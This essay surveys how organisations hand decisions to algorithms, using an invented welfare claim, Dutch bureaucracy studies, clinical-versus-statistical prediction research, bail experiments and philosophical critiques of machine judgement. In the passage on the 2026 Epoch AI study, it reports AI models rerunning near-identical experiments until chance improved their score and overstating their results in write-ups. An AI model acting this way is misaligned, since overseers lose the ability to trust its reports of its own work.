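# Losing human judgement to machines: what is at stake when algorithms take over decisions in organisations

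## Decisions, judgement and how organisations hand them over

Companies, hospitals and public offices decide questions such as whom to hire, which patient a doctor should see first, and who receives a benefit and how much. For a long time, people made nearly all of these decisions, following rules but with some room to depart from them. Software now does part of this work, and in some offices all of it. An algorithmic decision is one in which a computer system's output determines the outcome, formally or in practice. The decision subject is the person the decision is about.

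Philosophers and management scholars have argued that organisations lose something when they hand decisions to software, even if the software decides well. They worry about judgement, which here means deciding a particular case by weighing its context, the values at stake and the possible outcomes when no rule settles the answer. Their opponents reply that human judgement is often worse than its reputation, and that organisations owe people good decisions, whoever or whatever makes them.

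How common the practice is depends on what one counts. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, reports a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. According to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of American managers report that their firm has at least one such tool, against an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. This definition is broad enough to include scheduling programs and tools that only record working hours. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), cites for contrast a 2024 survey of European enterprises that put the share of firms at 14.5%. EPRS also judges that most current tools assist managers rather than fully automate their decisions.

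### The steps of a decision

In an invented case, a roofer named Owen has torn a shoulder muscle and applies to the welfare office for a monthly payment. By law, people qualify if they cannot work and have less than £6,000 in savings, but the office may waive the savings limit where a refusal would cause undue hardship. Owen's bank statement shows £7,400. In a covering letter, he explains that £2,900 of it will pay for his mother's funeral next week.

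Before anyone opens Owen's file, somebody has chosen the goal. Legislators wanted to prevent poverty among people who cannot work, without supporting those who have means of their own, and the office's managers may have added aims, such as clearing every claim within ten days. A caseworker then gathers facts (the bank statement, the doctor's note, the letter) and predicts how long Owen's shoulder will keep him off roofs. Next she weighs whether funeral money is really savings in the sense the legislators had in mind, and what the office would owe the claimant who paid for a funeral by credit card last month if it waived the limit for Owen. She decides and explains the decision to Owen, and if he thinks it is wrong, someone, preferably a different person, hears his appeal. Real offices do not keep strictly to this order. A caseworker who has started weighing often finds that she needs another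 fact and rings up to ask for it.

Three kinds of software can take over parts of the sequence. The first applies written rules. Programmers turn the law into conditions and consequences (if savings reach £6,000, refuse), and the program applies them exactly as written. The second is a trained statistical model. Designers supply thousands of old claims with known results, and the computer derives from them a formula that estimates an unknown fact about a new claim. Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, explain that organisations move from rules to trained models because experts can write rules only for what they can state, and much of what they know about complex tasks is tacit. The third and newest kind is a language-model agent, which combines a model trained on enormous amounts of text with the means to read documents, write letters, operate other software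 and carry out a series of steps towards a goal.

| Step | Written rule | Trained statistical model | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Legislators and managers choose it beforehand | Designers choose what to predict | Can propose a goal; the office has to adopt it |
| Gathering facts | Fetches listed items, such as a bank balance | Uses the data fields that designers selected | Reads the covering letter and can ask for the undertaker's invoice |
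| Predicting | None | Its main use: for instance, the chance that Owen is still off work in six months | Can offer an estimate, which the office would need to test |
| Weighing | Only as the drafters fixed it in advance | Only as the formula and past cases fix it | Can set out considerations for and against a waiver and recommend one |
| Deciding | Refuses: £7,400 is over the limit | Gives a yes or no once somebody sets a cut-off score | Can enter a decision if the office permits it |
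| Explaining | Cites the clause | Can list the factors that moved the score | Writes Owen a letter, which may or may not match what produced the outcome |
| Hearing appeals | Repeats the sum | Scores the corrected data again | Reads the objection and can revise the outcome |

Owen is refused under the written rule. The statistical model ignores the funeral unless its designers happened to include a field for it. Only the agent can use the covering letter, and only the agent has a substantive entry in every row. Much of the writing on judgement in organisations predates such agents and assumes that people do the weighing. There is a separate philosophical dispute about whether an agent that produces a sensible paragraph about the funeral has weighed anything.

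Governments have started mostly with the first and last steps of the sequence, gathering facts and explaining. A World Economic Forum framework covers 70 government functions, half of them rated ready for AI agents now, according to the trade outlet PYMNTS in *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026). Managing appointments, validating documents and giving out public information top the list. A trial nearer the middle of the sequence had mixed results. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Habib and colleagues (2026) used a locally run language model and a topic-sorting model to track the progress of cases at a large Canadian child-welfare agency. The tracking worked, but the models missed the case histories that called for discretionary judgement grounded in social-work training, which is where practitioners would have wanted the help. The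 trial covered one agency and used tools that could run on its own computers, so it does not show how the strongest agents of late 2026 would handle the same cases.

### Aids, filters and full automation

The software's place in the process also matters. A decision aid recommends, scores or flags while a person formally decides. Michigan uses one for food assistance, Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. The software looks for possible errors in a claim before a caseworker approves it, and a state spokesperson says the caseworker remains responsible for every decision. Officials have not disclosed how often the software flags claims wrongly.

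A filter determines which cases a person sees, or sees first. Nevada's system for the same benefit assigns risk scores to potential errors, and caseworkers start with the cases most likely to contain mistakes. The software does not refuse anyone the benefit, but because staff hours are limited, caseworkers may never review a case at the bottom of such a queue.

Under full automation the output takes effect without anyone examining the case. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that computers made 77% of Dutch child-benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that people submit each year. Officials handled the rest, which for tax were the returns that fraud-risk rules had flagged. The Dutch tax system therefore fully automates the decision for most taxpayers and acts as a filter for the others, whose returns it passes to an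 official. Binns and Veale, in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, identify this as a difficulty for the law, because a process that mixes manual and automatic stages can leave particular groups of people with no human decision-maker.

The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects on them are legal or otherwise significant, with exceptions for consent, contracts and authorisation by statute, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. The rule may not apply when an organisation keeps a person at the end of the process, so it matters a good deal whether that person plays any part in the decision.

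Managers usually defend automating some cases by saying that it frees staff for the hard ones. The Kansas labour department defends its new system this way, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). Software decides some claims, and workers concentrate on those that need human judgement. This works only if someone can tell in advance which cases are hard. Owen's case looks easy because £7,400 is more than £6,000.

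These arrangements also change over time. Raisch and Krakowski describe how experienced personnel managers at the bank JP Morgan Chase worked with an AI system for a year to find reliable predictors of a job candidate's later performance and remove the biased ones. The bank then automated the assessment of candidates on those criteria. The managers' work with a system that began as an aid had made it possible to assess candidates without them.

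### From the counter to the system designer

The standard account of how a public office hands its decisions over to machines dates from well before language models. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) trace the change through two Dutch cases, student grants and speeding fines. They start from what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats, public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, or room to choose within the rules.

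Until the mid-1960s, the officials who awarded Dutch student grants knew most of their applicants. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. They could also give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department turned down students he had seen arriving by car.

Then the department bought computers, at first only to store records and print letters. Bovens and Zouridis think that the standardisation that followed is built into automation, because an office has to standardise the earlier steps before it can automate a later one. A printed letter needs a template, and a template needs a fixed list of outcomes. To sort applicants into those outcomes, officials need a standard method of assessment, which requires the same facts about everyone, so the office standardises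 the application form too. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the decision the computer proposed, though they were still formally responsible for it.

Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. A 1986 law confirmed this arrangement, in which clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a student reached a human assessor only by lodging an objection. From the mid-1990s, students increasingly entered their own data, the agency connected its computers to those of the tax authority and the municipalities, and the clerks began to disappear as well. In the resulting system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles routine cases, and staff instead design and link systems, manage production, or answer questions and complaints.

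Decisions about speeding fines also passed from people to computers, and did so faster. Before 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine, and a judge made the final decision. Afterwards a camera photographed the number plate and a central agency's computer sent out a fixed fine. The new law also removed the chance drivers had of paying less if they could prove that a traffic sign had been missing.

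Discretion survived these changes but moved to the designers, lawyers and IT experts who decided what vague terms in the statute would mean in code and which databases to connect. Bovens and Zouridis argue that these people became policy makers, as Lipsky's officials had been. The student-grant software, for instance, applied the rules on travel expenses according to one interpretation, which an administrative court later rejected.

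However, the designer's power is not quite the same as the official's, because the designer writes a rule for every student without meeting any of them, while the official decided about this student. The freedom to choose has passed from the official to the designer, but nobody may be judging the particular case any more, at least until somebody objects. In *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* (2023), McCann also denies that the algorithm is itself a site of discretion, and locates the danger in changed relations between the people involved, which can reduce the discretion that legislators and the public expect officials to use.

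Bovens and Zouridis do not regret the loss of the old offices. Software ended the penalty for arriving by car, and they cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems supported them fully. In the same research, most errors arose where systems gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on them too heavily, so Bovens and Zouridis suspect that the screen-level office is the worst of the three. They criticise the system-level office for its rigidity, since treating people alike when their circumstances differ is also arbitrary. They propose hardship clauses, panels of citizens who review the system, parliamentary scrutiny of how statutes become code, and publication of the decision trees.

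The account has limits, some of them stated in the original work. It covers large offices that process thousands of similar cases, and it fits best where the law has an if-then form. Statutes that list interests for an official to weigh were much harder to automate, at least while automation relied mainly on written rules. Zouridis and colleagues returned to the subject in a 2020 chapter and found that software developers had gained still more latitude and that data analysts, who look for patterns that might indicate fraud, had joined them. In the Dutch tax and child-benefit systems, even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from the surrounding process. But the chapter also reports Jorna and Wagenaar's finding that front-line staff kept some freedom of interpretation, which the technology concealed. Ministers and senior managers still hold formal authority over the developers,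 as they did over the officials.

### Four alleged losses

Critics of handing decisions to algorithms allege four losses. People who no longer decide cases lose the skill of deciding them, or never acquire it. When an outcome is wrong, there may be nobody who can properly answer for it. The person the decision is about may get a result, even a well-written letter, without getting reasons from another person. And the organisation may stop learning, because its members no longer handle the odd cases or have the disagreements that used to teach them something.

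Any of these can matter for its consequences or in itself, and evidence about one may be useless for the other. Suppose the caseworkers in Owen's office lose their skill at reading covering letters. Someone may object that the office will then decide badly, or will be helpless when the system breaks down. Researchers can test this by counting errors before and after, or by giving the staff a pile of claims with the software switched off. They might find the loss harmless, as the loss of many old skills has been. Someone else may hold that exercising skilled judgement is part of what makes work worth doing. Error counts are irrelevant to that claim, which calls for an argument about what a good working life contains, and probably for asking the people who do the work.

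The same holds for reasons. If Owen needs them to spot a mistake and appeal, a machine-written letter that served him equally well would make up for the loss, and a trial could compare the two. If the office owes him an explanation from a person as a matter of respect, no improvement in the letter will help. Surveys can establish how many people feel slighted by a machine's refusal, but not whether they are right to. If the software wrongly refuses fewer people, that also benefits claimants, so even someone convinced that human reasons matter in themselves still has to decide how many wrongful refusals a human explanation is worth.

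## Human and statistical decisions compared for accuracy

The case for letting software decide rests mostly on a long record of comparisons in which simple formulas matched or beat experienced people. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq concludes that governments owe people better decisions, whether or not a human makes them.

### Adding up scores

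The psychologist Paul Meehl established the modern form of this comparison in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared predictions that experts and formulas make from the same facts about a person, where the outcome can later be checked. The expert combines the facts in their head, which Meehl called the clinical method, while the formula combines them by a fixed rule, which he called the statistical method (later writers often say "mechanical"). Meehl reviewed about twenty studies and found almost none in which the experts clearly did better.

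*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) begins with a typical case, parole in Pennsylvania. The state's parole board considers prisoners with maximum terms of two years or more once they have served half of that maximum. The board sees many prisoners, has similar facts about each, and can find out later how those it released behaved.

The formula does not have to be clever. In the 1970s Robyn Dawes showed that a formula giving every fact the same weight often predicts about as well as one with carefully estimated weights. Neumann et al. (2021) give the example of adding up an applicant's test score, grade and interview rating. Because these use different scales, the scores need standardising first: subtract the average for all applicants, then divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. An invented firm with one vacancy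 and three applicants would get this:

| Applicant | Test (average 60, spread 10) | Grade (average 7.0, spread 0.5) | Interview (average 3.0, spread 0.8) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 75, so +1.5 | 7.5, so +1.0 | 2.6, so −0.5 | +2.0 |
| Piet | 55, so −0.5 | 7.0, so 0 | 4.2, so +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Rosa | 65, so +0.5 | 6.75, so −0.5 | 3.4, so +0.5 | +0.5 |

Nadia gets the job. Adding the raw numbers would have put Rosa ahead of Piet, only because test scores are bigger numbers than interview ratings. A manager who had spent a pleasant hour with Piet might want to hire him, but the formula would rank him first only if the interview counted for more than one and a half times as much as each of the other scores. Across a large pool of applicants, the exact weights matter less than one might expect. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), citing Dawes, note in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data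 Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* that a formula keeps most of its predictive power when the weights change, unless a weight that should be positive turns negative. Some designers round the weights on purpose. *Psychological AI* describes a model that does this to better predict whether defendants will turn up in court.

In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 136 studies comparing experts' predictions about health and behaviour with those made by formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In many of the studies, the two were about equally accurate.

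The gap is wider in hiring. Kuncel and colleagues pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of job applicants and students, and measured accuracy by correlation, which is 0 for useless predictions and 1 for perfect ones. For later job performance, formulas averaged 0.44 and experts 0.28. The figures were 0.31 and 0.16 for results in job training, 0.42 and 0.36 for promotion, and 0.58 and 0.48 for students' grades. The formulas did better in all sixteen samples of workers, even though the experts knew the jobs and the organisations and often had more information about the applicants than the formulas used. The experts did better in only one of the nine student samples, which had 38 students.

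Kuncel and colleagues estimate that a firm hiring three applicants in ten loses about a quarter of its selection system's improvement in the rate of acceptable hires if experts, rather than a formula, combine the information. Their evidence is fairly thin, since it covers only about two thousand workers and some of it dates from the 1940s. With the strictest correction for formulas that fit their original sample too closely, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the outcomes, although the experts did no better. The formulas' correlation of 0.44 with job performance also accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, so even they predict any one applicant's performance poorly.

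### Inconsistent experts

Kuncel and colleagues conclude from earlier reviews that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it. In the invented firm, a person had to conduct the interview and rate it before the formula could add up the scores.

Experts have trouble combining facts consistently, as a procedure that psychologists have used since the 1960s shows. A researcher takes an expert's past judgements and works out how much weight the expert gave each fact on average. These average weights make up a formula, a "model of the judge", which applies the expert's own policy to every new case. The expert does not follow that policy exactly, and will count past achievements heavily for one candidate and lightly for the next. According to Kuncel and colleagues, the model is consistently more accurate than the expert, and what experts know beyond a simple weighted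 sum usually adds little or nothing. The expert's departures from the policy therefore do not seem to reflect insight.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of unwanted variation "noise" in their 2021 book *Noise*. A courthouse has noise if the same defendant could get probation from one judge and five years from another, even if the average sentence is right, whereas it has a bias if every judge is too harsh. Sentences vary partly because some judges are consistently harsher, partly because judges differ over which cases they consider serious, and partly because the same judge decides differently on different days. At one insurance company, two underwriters who priced the same risk typically differed by 55%, while executives had expected about 10%.

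Much similar evidence comes from courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, describes extreme differences between judges in asylum and immigration cases, even though cases are assigned at random. Judges also tend to use fewer facts than they think they do. In one experiment on bail, a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of three quarters of the participants.

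A formula removes all this variation, since the same facts always produce the same score. But some of that variation is disagreement about values. Two judges can agree that a defendant has a 30% chance of reoffending and still disagree about whether to jail someone at that risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat such differences as preferences for one kind of error over the other, which need not be irrational. An office that adopts a cut-off score settles that question for every judge and defendant, and consistent results do not show that it was settled well.

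### Bail decisions and the missing outcomes

In most of the older studies, people made predictions for research purposes. Bail allows a test on real decisions, because American judges choose millions of times a year whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) analysed cases in which the law required judges to consider only the risk that a released defendant would flee or be arrested again. Assessing that risk is a prediction, so the researchers trained a statistical model to make it from the defendants' records.

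Comparing the model with the judges is hard because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. D'Amour (2025) observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data come from the same decision system that the researchers hope to improve. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge jails 40 who made threats in the courtroom, and 12 of the 60 released miss their hearing. A researcher with only the records might assume that one in five of the jailed defendants would also have missed theirs, and conclude that the judge jailed all 40 needlessly. But the judge may have used the threats, which the records omit, to pick out the riskier defendants.

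Kleinberg and colleagues got round much of this because courts assign cases to judges at random and some judges are more lenient than others. As a simplified example, suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants, and the lenient judge releases 900 while the strict one releases 800. The researchers then use the model to pick the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 and count them as jailed. That leaves 800 released defendants in each group, and the researchers know how all of them behaved. If the model's 800 commit fewer offences than the strict judge's 800, the model's selection was better. The method does not cover defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed, and for them the researchers had to try a range of assumptions.

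In simulations of bail decisions, the model's choices would have cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Racial disparities could fall at the same time. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, though the abstract reports reductions in every category, including violent crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the errors of the judges, who released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. The judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release risky defendants held for something minor. Strict judges drew their extra detainees from the whole range of risk rather than only from the next riskiest defendants. A model that imitated the judges' decisions did better than the judges, much as older research on such models would suggest.

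These results are striking, but they don't come from an experiment run by a court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial that came closer to one and had a different result. The trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomised whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history. Randomising also helps with the missing outcomes. Nobody can count the people on cash bail who would have behaved well without it. But the total number of people who would behave well if released should be about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's errors from the other's.

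Seeing the score did not significantly change how often the judge made wrong decisions. Without the score, the judge's decisions differed from its recommendation in about 30% of cases, and seeing it raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points. Following the score alone would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. Replacing the judge with a 2024 language model also gave worse results.

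The two findings are compatible because they concern different models. Kleinberg and colleagues built a flexible model from a large body of data, and they show that a good model could probably beat these judges. Most tools in use are older and simpler. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one advanced machine-learning system in use for crime risk, at the Pennsylvania parole board. For the pretrial tools, they cite a review that puts accuracy between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a court cannot assume that the model it has bought is a good one. The Dane County recommendation also depends on how much misbehaviour the county is prepared to tolerate, so some of its harshness may come from officials' choices rather than poor prediction.

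### When people overrule the formula

Many organisations give a manager or judge a score and let them depart from it. That makes sense if they do so when they know something the score leaves out.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs. The firms introduced a test that rated applicants, and employees hired with its help stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still choose a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. If they did this because they knew something useful that the test missed, the people hired by managers who made more exceptions should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires. They left sooner, which suggests that many of the exceptions were mistakes or favours.

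Bail judges do little better on average. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The other 10% did better. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the researchers went back to the case reports to see what these judges might have noticed. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts misconduct poorly. With only 62 judges in the sample, this is suggestive at best, but it is evidence that some judges have the skill that defenders of human judgement describe and that most do not.

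Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reached a similar conclusion about machines more generally in 2024, when they pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses came mainly in decision tasks. When people alone outperformed the machine, combining the two tended to help. The findings are now dated, because the systems tested predate current models by several generations.

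### Results from 2026

The largest recent study supports combining human and statistical judgement. It covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies (bowel examinations) at hospitals of the US Veterans Health Administration. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that 42 randomly selected facilities received a device that marks suspicious spots for the doctor during the examination. The share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that may become cancer, rose from 50.7% to 54.9%. At 97 facilities without the device, it fell from 51.8% to 51.1%. The gain did not depend on a doctor's speciality or years since qualifying. Of the doctors who had been finding adenomas in fewer than 40% of examinations, 55% reached that level with the device, compared with 20% at the other facilities.

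Here the device points to a spot and the doctor looks again, which takes seconds, and can see at once whether the spot needs attention. A judge would learn much less from looking again at a defendant. The study compares doctors who have the device with doctors who do not, so it does not measure how well the device would do by itself. Half of the doctors who answered a survey complained of too many false alarms.

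AI research is a harder test, because deciding which experiment to run next looks much more like judgement than adding up scores does. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts the same eight open-ended research problems, with at least two experts on each. The models and experts only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI program wrote and ran all the code. The standard for each problem was the best expert attempt. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it needed less than half as much computing time to reach comparable results. It cost $282 a run on average, against $9,123 for an expert.

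This undermines the idea that machines do well only where somebody has reduced a task to a few scores. However, Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with a quick and reliable measure of success. They also made "messy" versions of four of the problems, in which the models did not know how their work would be scored. The efficiency of the two models tested fell by about half, though with only four problems the drop could be chance. The experts were also better at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. The strongest experts measured early on how much results varied by chance and ignored any gain smaller than that, whereas the model Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a newly invented component, but none of the experts' submissions did either.

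The research group Epoch AI gave models a longer task and got much poorer results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that two models each received 3,000 hours of computing time to devise a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the human method. The better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of that method's gain once the evaluators allowed for its slowness. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and they overstated their results in their write-ups, so a person had to check everything. Newer models that had probably read the human paper in training came closer but still fell short.

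A failure to separate luck from improvement was a minor weakness in Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments, where the scoring kept the models on course, but it spoiled the results of the Epoch AI task. For an office thinking of handing over its decisions, having a reliable and prompt measure of success may therefore matter more than how difficult the decisions are.

### The wrong target

All of these comparisons need a measure of the right answer, and the available measure is often a substitute for what people care about. Arrests stand in for crimes, although many crimes are never discovered and the number of arrests depends on how many police officers a district has. Length of employment stands in for being a good employee. The colonoscopy study counted growths but did not follow patients to see whether fewer developed cancer.

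Good judgement can look like error when it is measured against the wrong target. A judge who gives a low-risk offender a long sentence may have predicted the risk correctly but be punishing a grave crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem, and it is one reason why Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail, where the law leaves judges fewer considerations other than risk. Likewise, a manager who overrules a hiring test may want someone who will train the others, even if that person leaves after a year.

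Two studies of research ideas show how much the standard for a correct answer matters. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and scored them on agreement with experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, compared with 50% for chance and an estimated 77% for the researchers' agreement with one another. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) used journals' decisions as the standard for research ideas in management. Eleven leading models did barely better than chance at sorting the ideas into four levels of quality, but models with extra training on past publication decisions did better than human experts. Those models had learned to predict what journals accept. If editors overlook a certain kind of good idea, a model that copies their decisions will overlook it too, and the test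 will not count this as an error.

In Owen's claim, the office can find out later whether his shoulder kept him from working on roofs, but no later event will show whether funeral money should have counted as savings. Researchers have mostly compared people and formulas on questions whose answers later became known, so their results apply to the predicting step of a decision and much less to the weighing.

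### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to relying entirely on formulas. Suppose a formula that is right nine times out of ten predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he broke his leg today. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, because the injury is decisive and so rare that no designer would have collected data on it.

Meehl did not think this vindicated the experts. People who are allowed to make exceptions for broken legs will also make them for things that only look like broken legs, and the harm is easy to underestimate. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. In 20 of them, some fact outside the data makes it wrong, and in the rest it is right 70% of the time. A reviewer who spots all 20 gains 20 correct decisions. But if she also overturns 50 ordinary cases on a hunch that is no better than chance, she loses the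 same number, because the formula had 35 of those cases right and only 15 are right after her changes.

The reviewer's value therefore depends on how well she can tell a decisive fact, like the broken leg, from a hunch. Most of the managers and judges in these studies apparently could not, though some judges could. To keep the benefit, an organisation could limit exceptions to a few kinds of plainly decisive fact, or find out whose exceptions turn out well and let those people make them. A language-model agent can do part of the task, since it can find the mention of the funeral in Owen's covering letter. But it cannot find a fact that nobody wrote down, which may come out only when a caseworker rings about something else.

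## Whether judgement is more than calculation

Studies of accuracy mostly compare predictions. An older line of criticism concerns how considerations are weighed in a decision. Some critics hold that calculation cannot do this weighing, others that machines should not do it even if they can. The criticism began with officials who had no machine making their decisions.

### Officials who calculated

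In 1971 American newspapers published the Pentagon Papers, a leaked Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote about them that year in "Lying in Politics", an essay for The New York Review of Books. Some of the officials behind the war had come from universities and think tanks, where they had trained in game theory and systems analysis. Arendt writes that these problem-solvers "did not judge, they calculated". They liked to use percentages, and one of them broke down America's aims in 1965 as 70% avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20% keeping South Vietnam out of Chinese hands and 10% giving its people a better life.

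Part of her argument is that only a gambler with nothing real at stake can safely act on probabilities. If advisers calculate that an action will probably not start a general war, even at odds of eighty to twenty, that does not entitle a government to take it, because the possible loss is so enormous.

A decision theorist would reply that this is bad calculation. A proper calculation multiplies the chance of each outcome by how much it matters, then adds the results. With invented numbers, an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 1,000 comes to 8 − 200 = −192, so the gamble should be rejected. But somebody has to judge that the loss would be as bad as 1,000, and Arendt thought that these officials were too remote from the war to know what a loss would mean. They also ignored facts they already had. In 1964 the CIA told President Johnson that the fall of Laos and South Vietnam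 would probably not bring down the rest of the region quickly, yet officials went on planning as if it would. Better use of the evidence would have helped there, so too much calculation does not explain that part of the failure.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quoted Arendt's contrast in *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords in what a user typed and turning the user's sentences into questions. *The Limits of Computation*, a study of ELIZA and its successors, reports that Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the program.

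Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions and might sometimes get them right. But he thought nobody should give them such tasks, because they would reach even the right answer on "bases no human being should be willing to accept". Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes his view that only humans should attempt some acts of thought, however intelligent machines become. He also distinguished deciding from choosing. SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains that he regarded deciding as a programmable computation, and choosing as the product of judgement, which also draws on things like emotion.

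Weizenbaum objected to machines making court decisions even when the decisions are correct, so no accuracy study can refute him. His objection therefore needs another reason, which according to the SSRC page is that machines lack compassion and wisdom. If compassion matters because compassionate judges sentence better, this is still a question about results, which researchers can test. But if the point is that nothing without compassion should sentence anyone, it is a moral claim about who may be a judge, and people who care mainly about getting the right sentence may not accept it.

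### Something at stake

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith set out the terms now used for this contrast, reckoning and judgement, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In his account, computers reckon, which means they manipulate representations, such as numbers or pixels, without any commitment to whether these match the world. Judgement, for Smith, is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and it has to suit the situation.

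Smith is impressed by machine learning. He thinks early AI failed because programmers tried to capture the world in tidy concepts and logical rules, whereas newer systems pick up huge numbers of weak patterns that human concepts miss. In his view, these systems still lack a relation to the world. To judge, a system would have to aim at reality itself, distinguishing things from its own representations of them and the actual from the possible and the impossible. It would also have to care about these differences, and Smith says, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher John Haugeland, that computers "don't give a damn".

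Suppose Owen's bank sends the welfare office another man's statement by mistake. A caseworker who notices that the payments look wrong for a roofer will want to check, because she knows Owen is a real person who may go without money. Software might also catch the mistake if its training or instructions lead it to compare the payments with his occupation. But on Smith's account, it would only be comparing records, and getting Owen's situation right would not matter to it.

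Smith concludes that people should use such systems only where they are prepared to take responsibility for every category, inference and piece of data involved. He fears that people will give machines tasks that require judgement, and that people will be so impressed by reckoning that they come to expect nothing more of one another.

His standard is demanding, and he admits that people often fail to meet it. A tired clerk working on the last file on a Friday may not care about the claimant either. The claimant gains little from the fact that the clerk could have cared, so an organisation choosing between clerks and software needs to know how often its clerks exercise judgement, and how well.

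Other philosophers would reject the contrast between judgement and calculation. Thomas Hobbes wrote in the seventeenth century that reason is "nothing but reckoning". For a utilitarian, the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, so finding it is a calculation. People struggle with it because they lack data and are biased towards themselves and their friends. On that view, a machine with no stake in the outcome might have an advantage.

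Some also suspect that "judgement" is a name for whatever machines cannot do yet. In the eighteenth century people took feats of mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, but they began to call such work mindless once machines could do it. Smith can answer that he is describing judgement as a relation to the world rather than a task, so no list of completed tasks counts against his claim. But this also makes it hard to say what evidence would show that a machine had started to judge.

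### Weber's two kinds of rationality

Management scholars have used these ideas, along with the work of the German sociologist Max Weber, to make an argument about organisations. For Weber, a decision is formally rational if it follows from general rules and calculation, whoever makes it, and substantively rational if it serves the values it is supposed to serve. Refusing Owen at £7,400 is formally rational. But the law is meant to prevent poverty, so the refusal is hard to call substantively rational if it leaves a man who cannot work with a debt for his mother's funeral.

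In *Insights from "the machine stops" to better understand rational assumptions*, Lindebaum, Vesa and Den Hond (2020) apply this distinction to algorithms. Their title refers to E. M. Forster's 1909 story about people who live underground and depend on a machine for everything, until it breaks down. They argue that algorithmic decision-making subordinates substantive rationality to formal rationality, so that values count only once somebody has put them in a form that a program can calculate with. They coined the word "calcucision" for a calculation whose output people treat as a decision.

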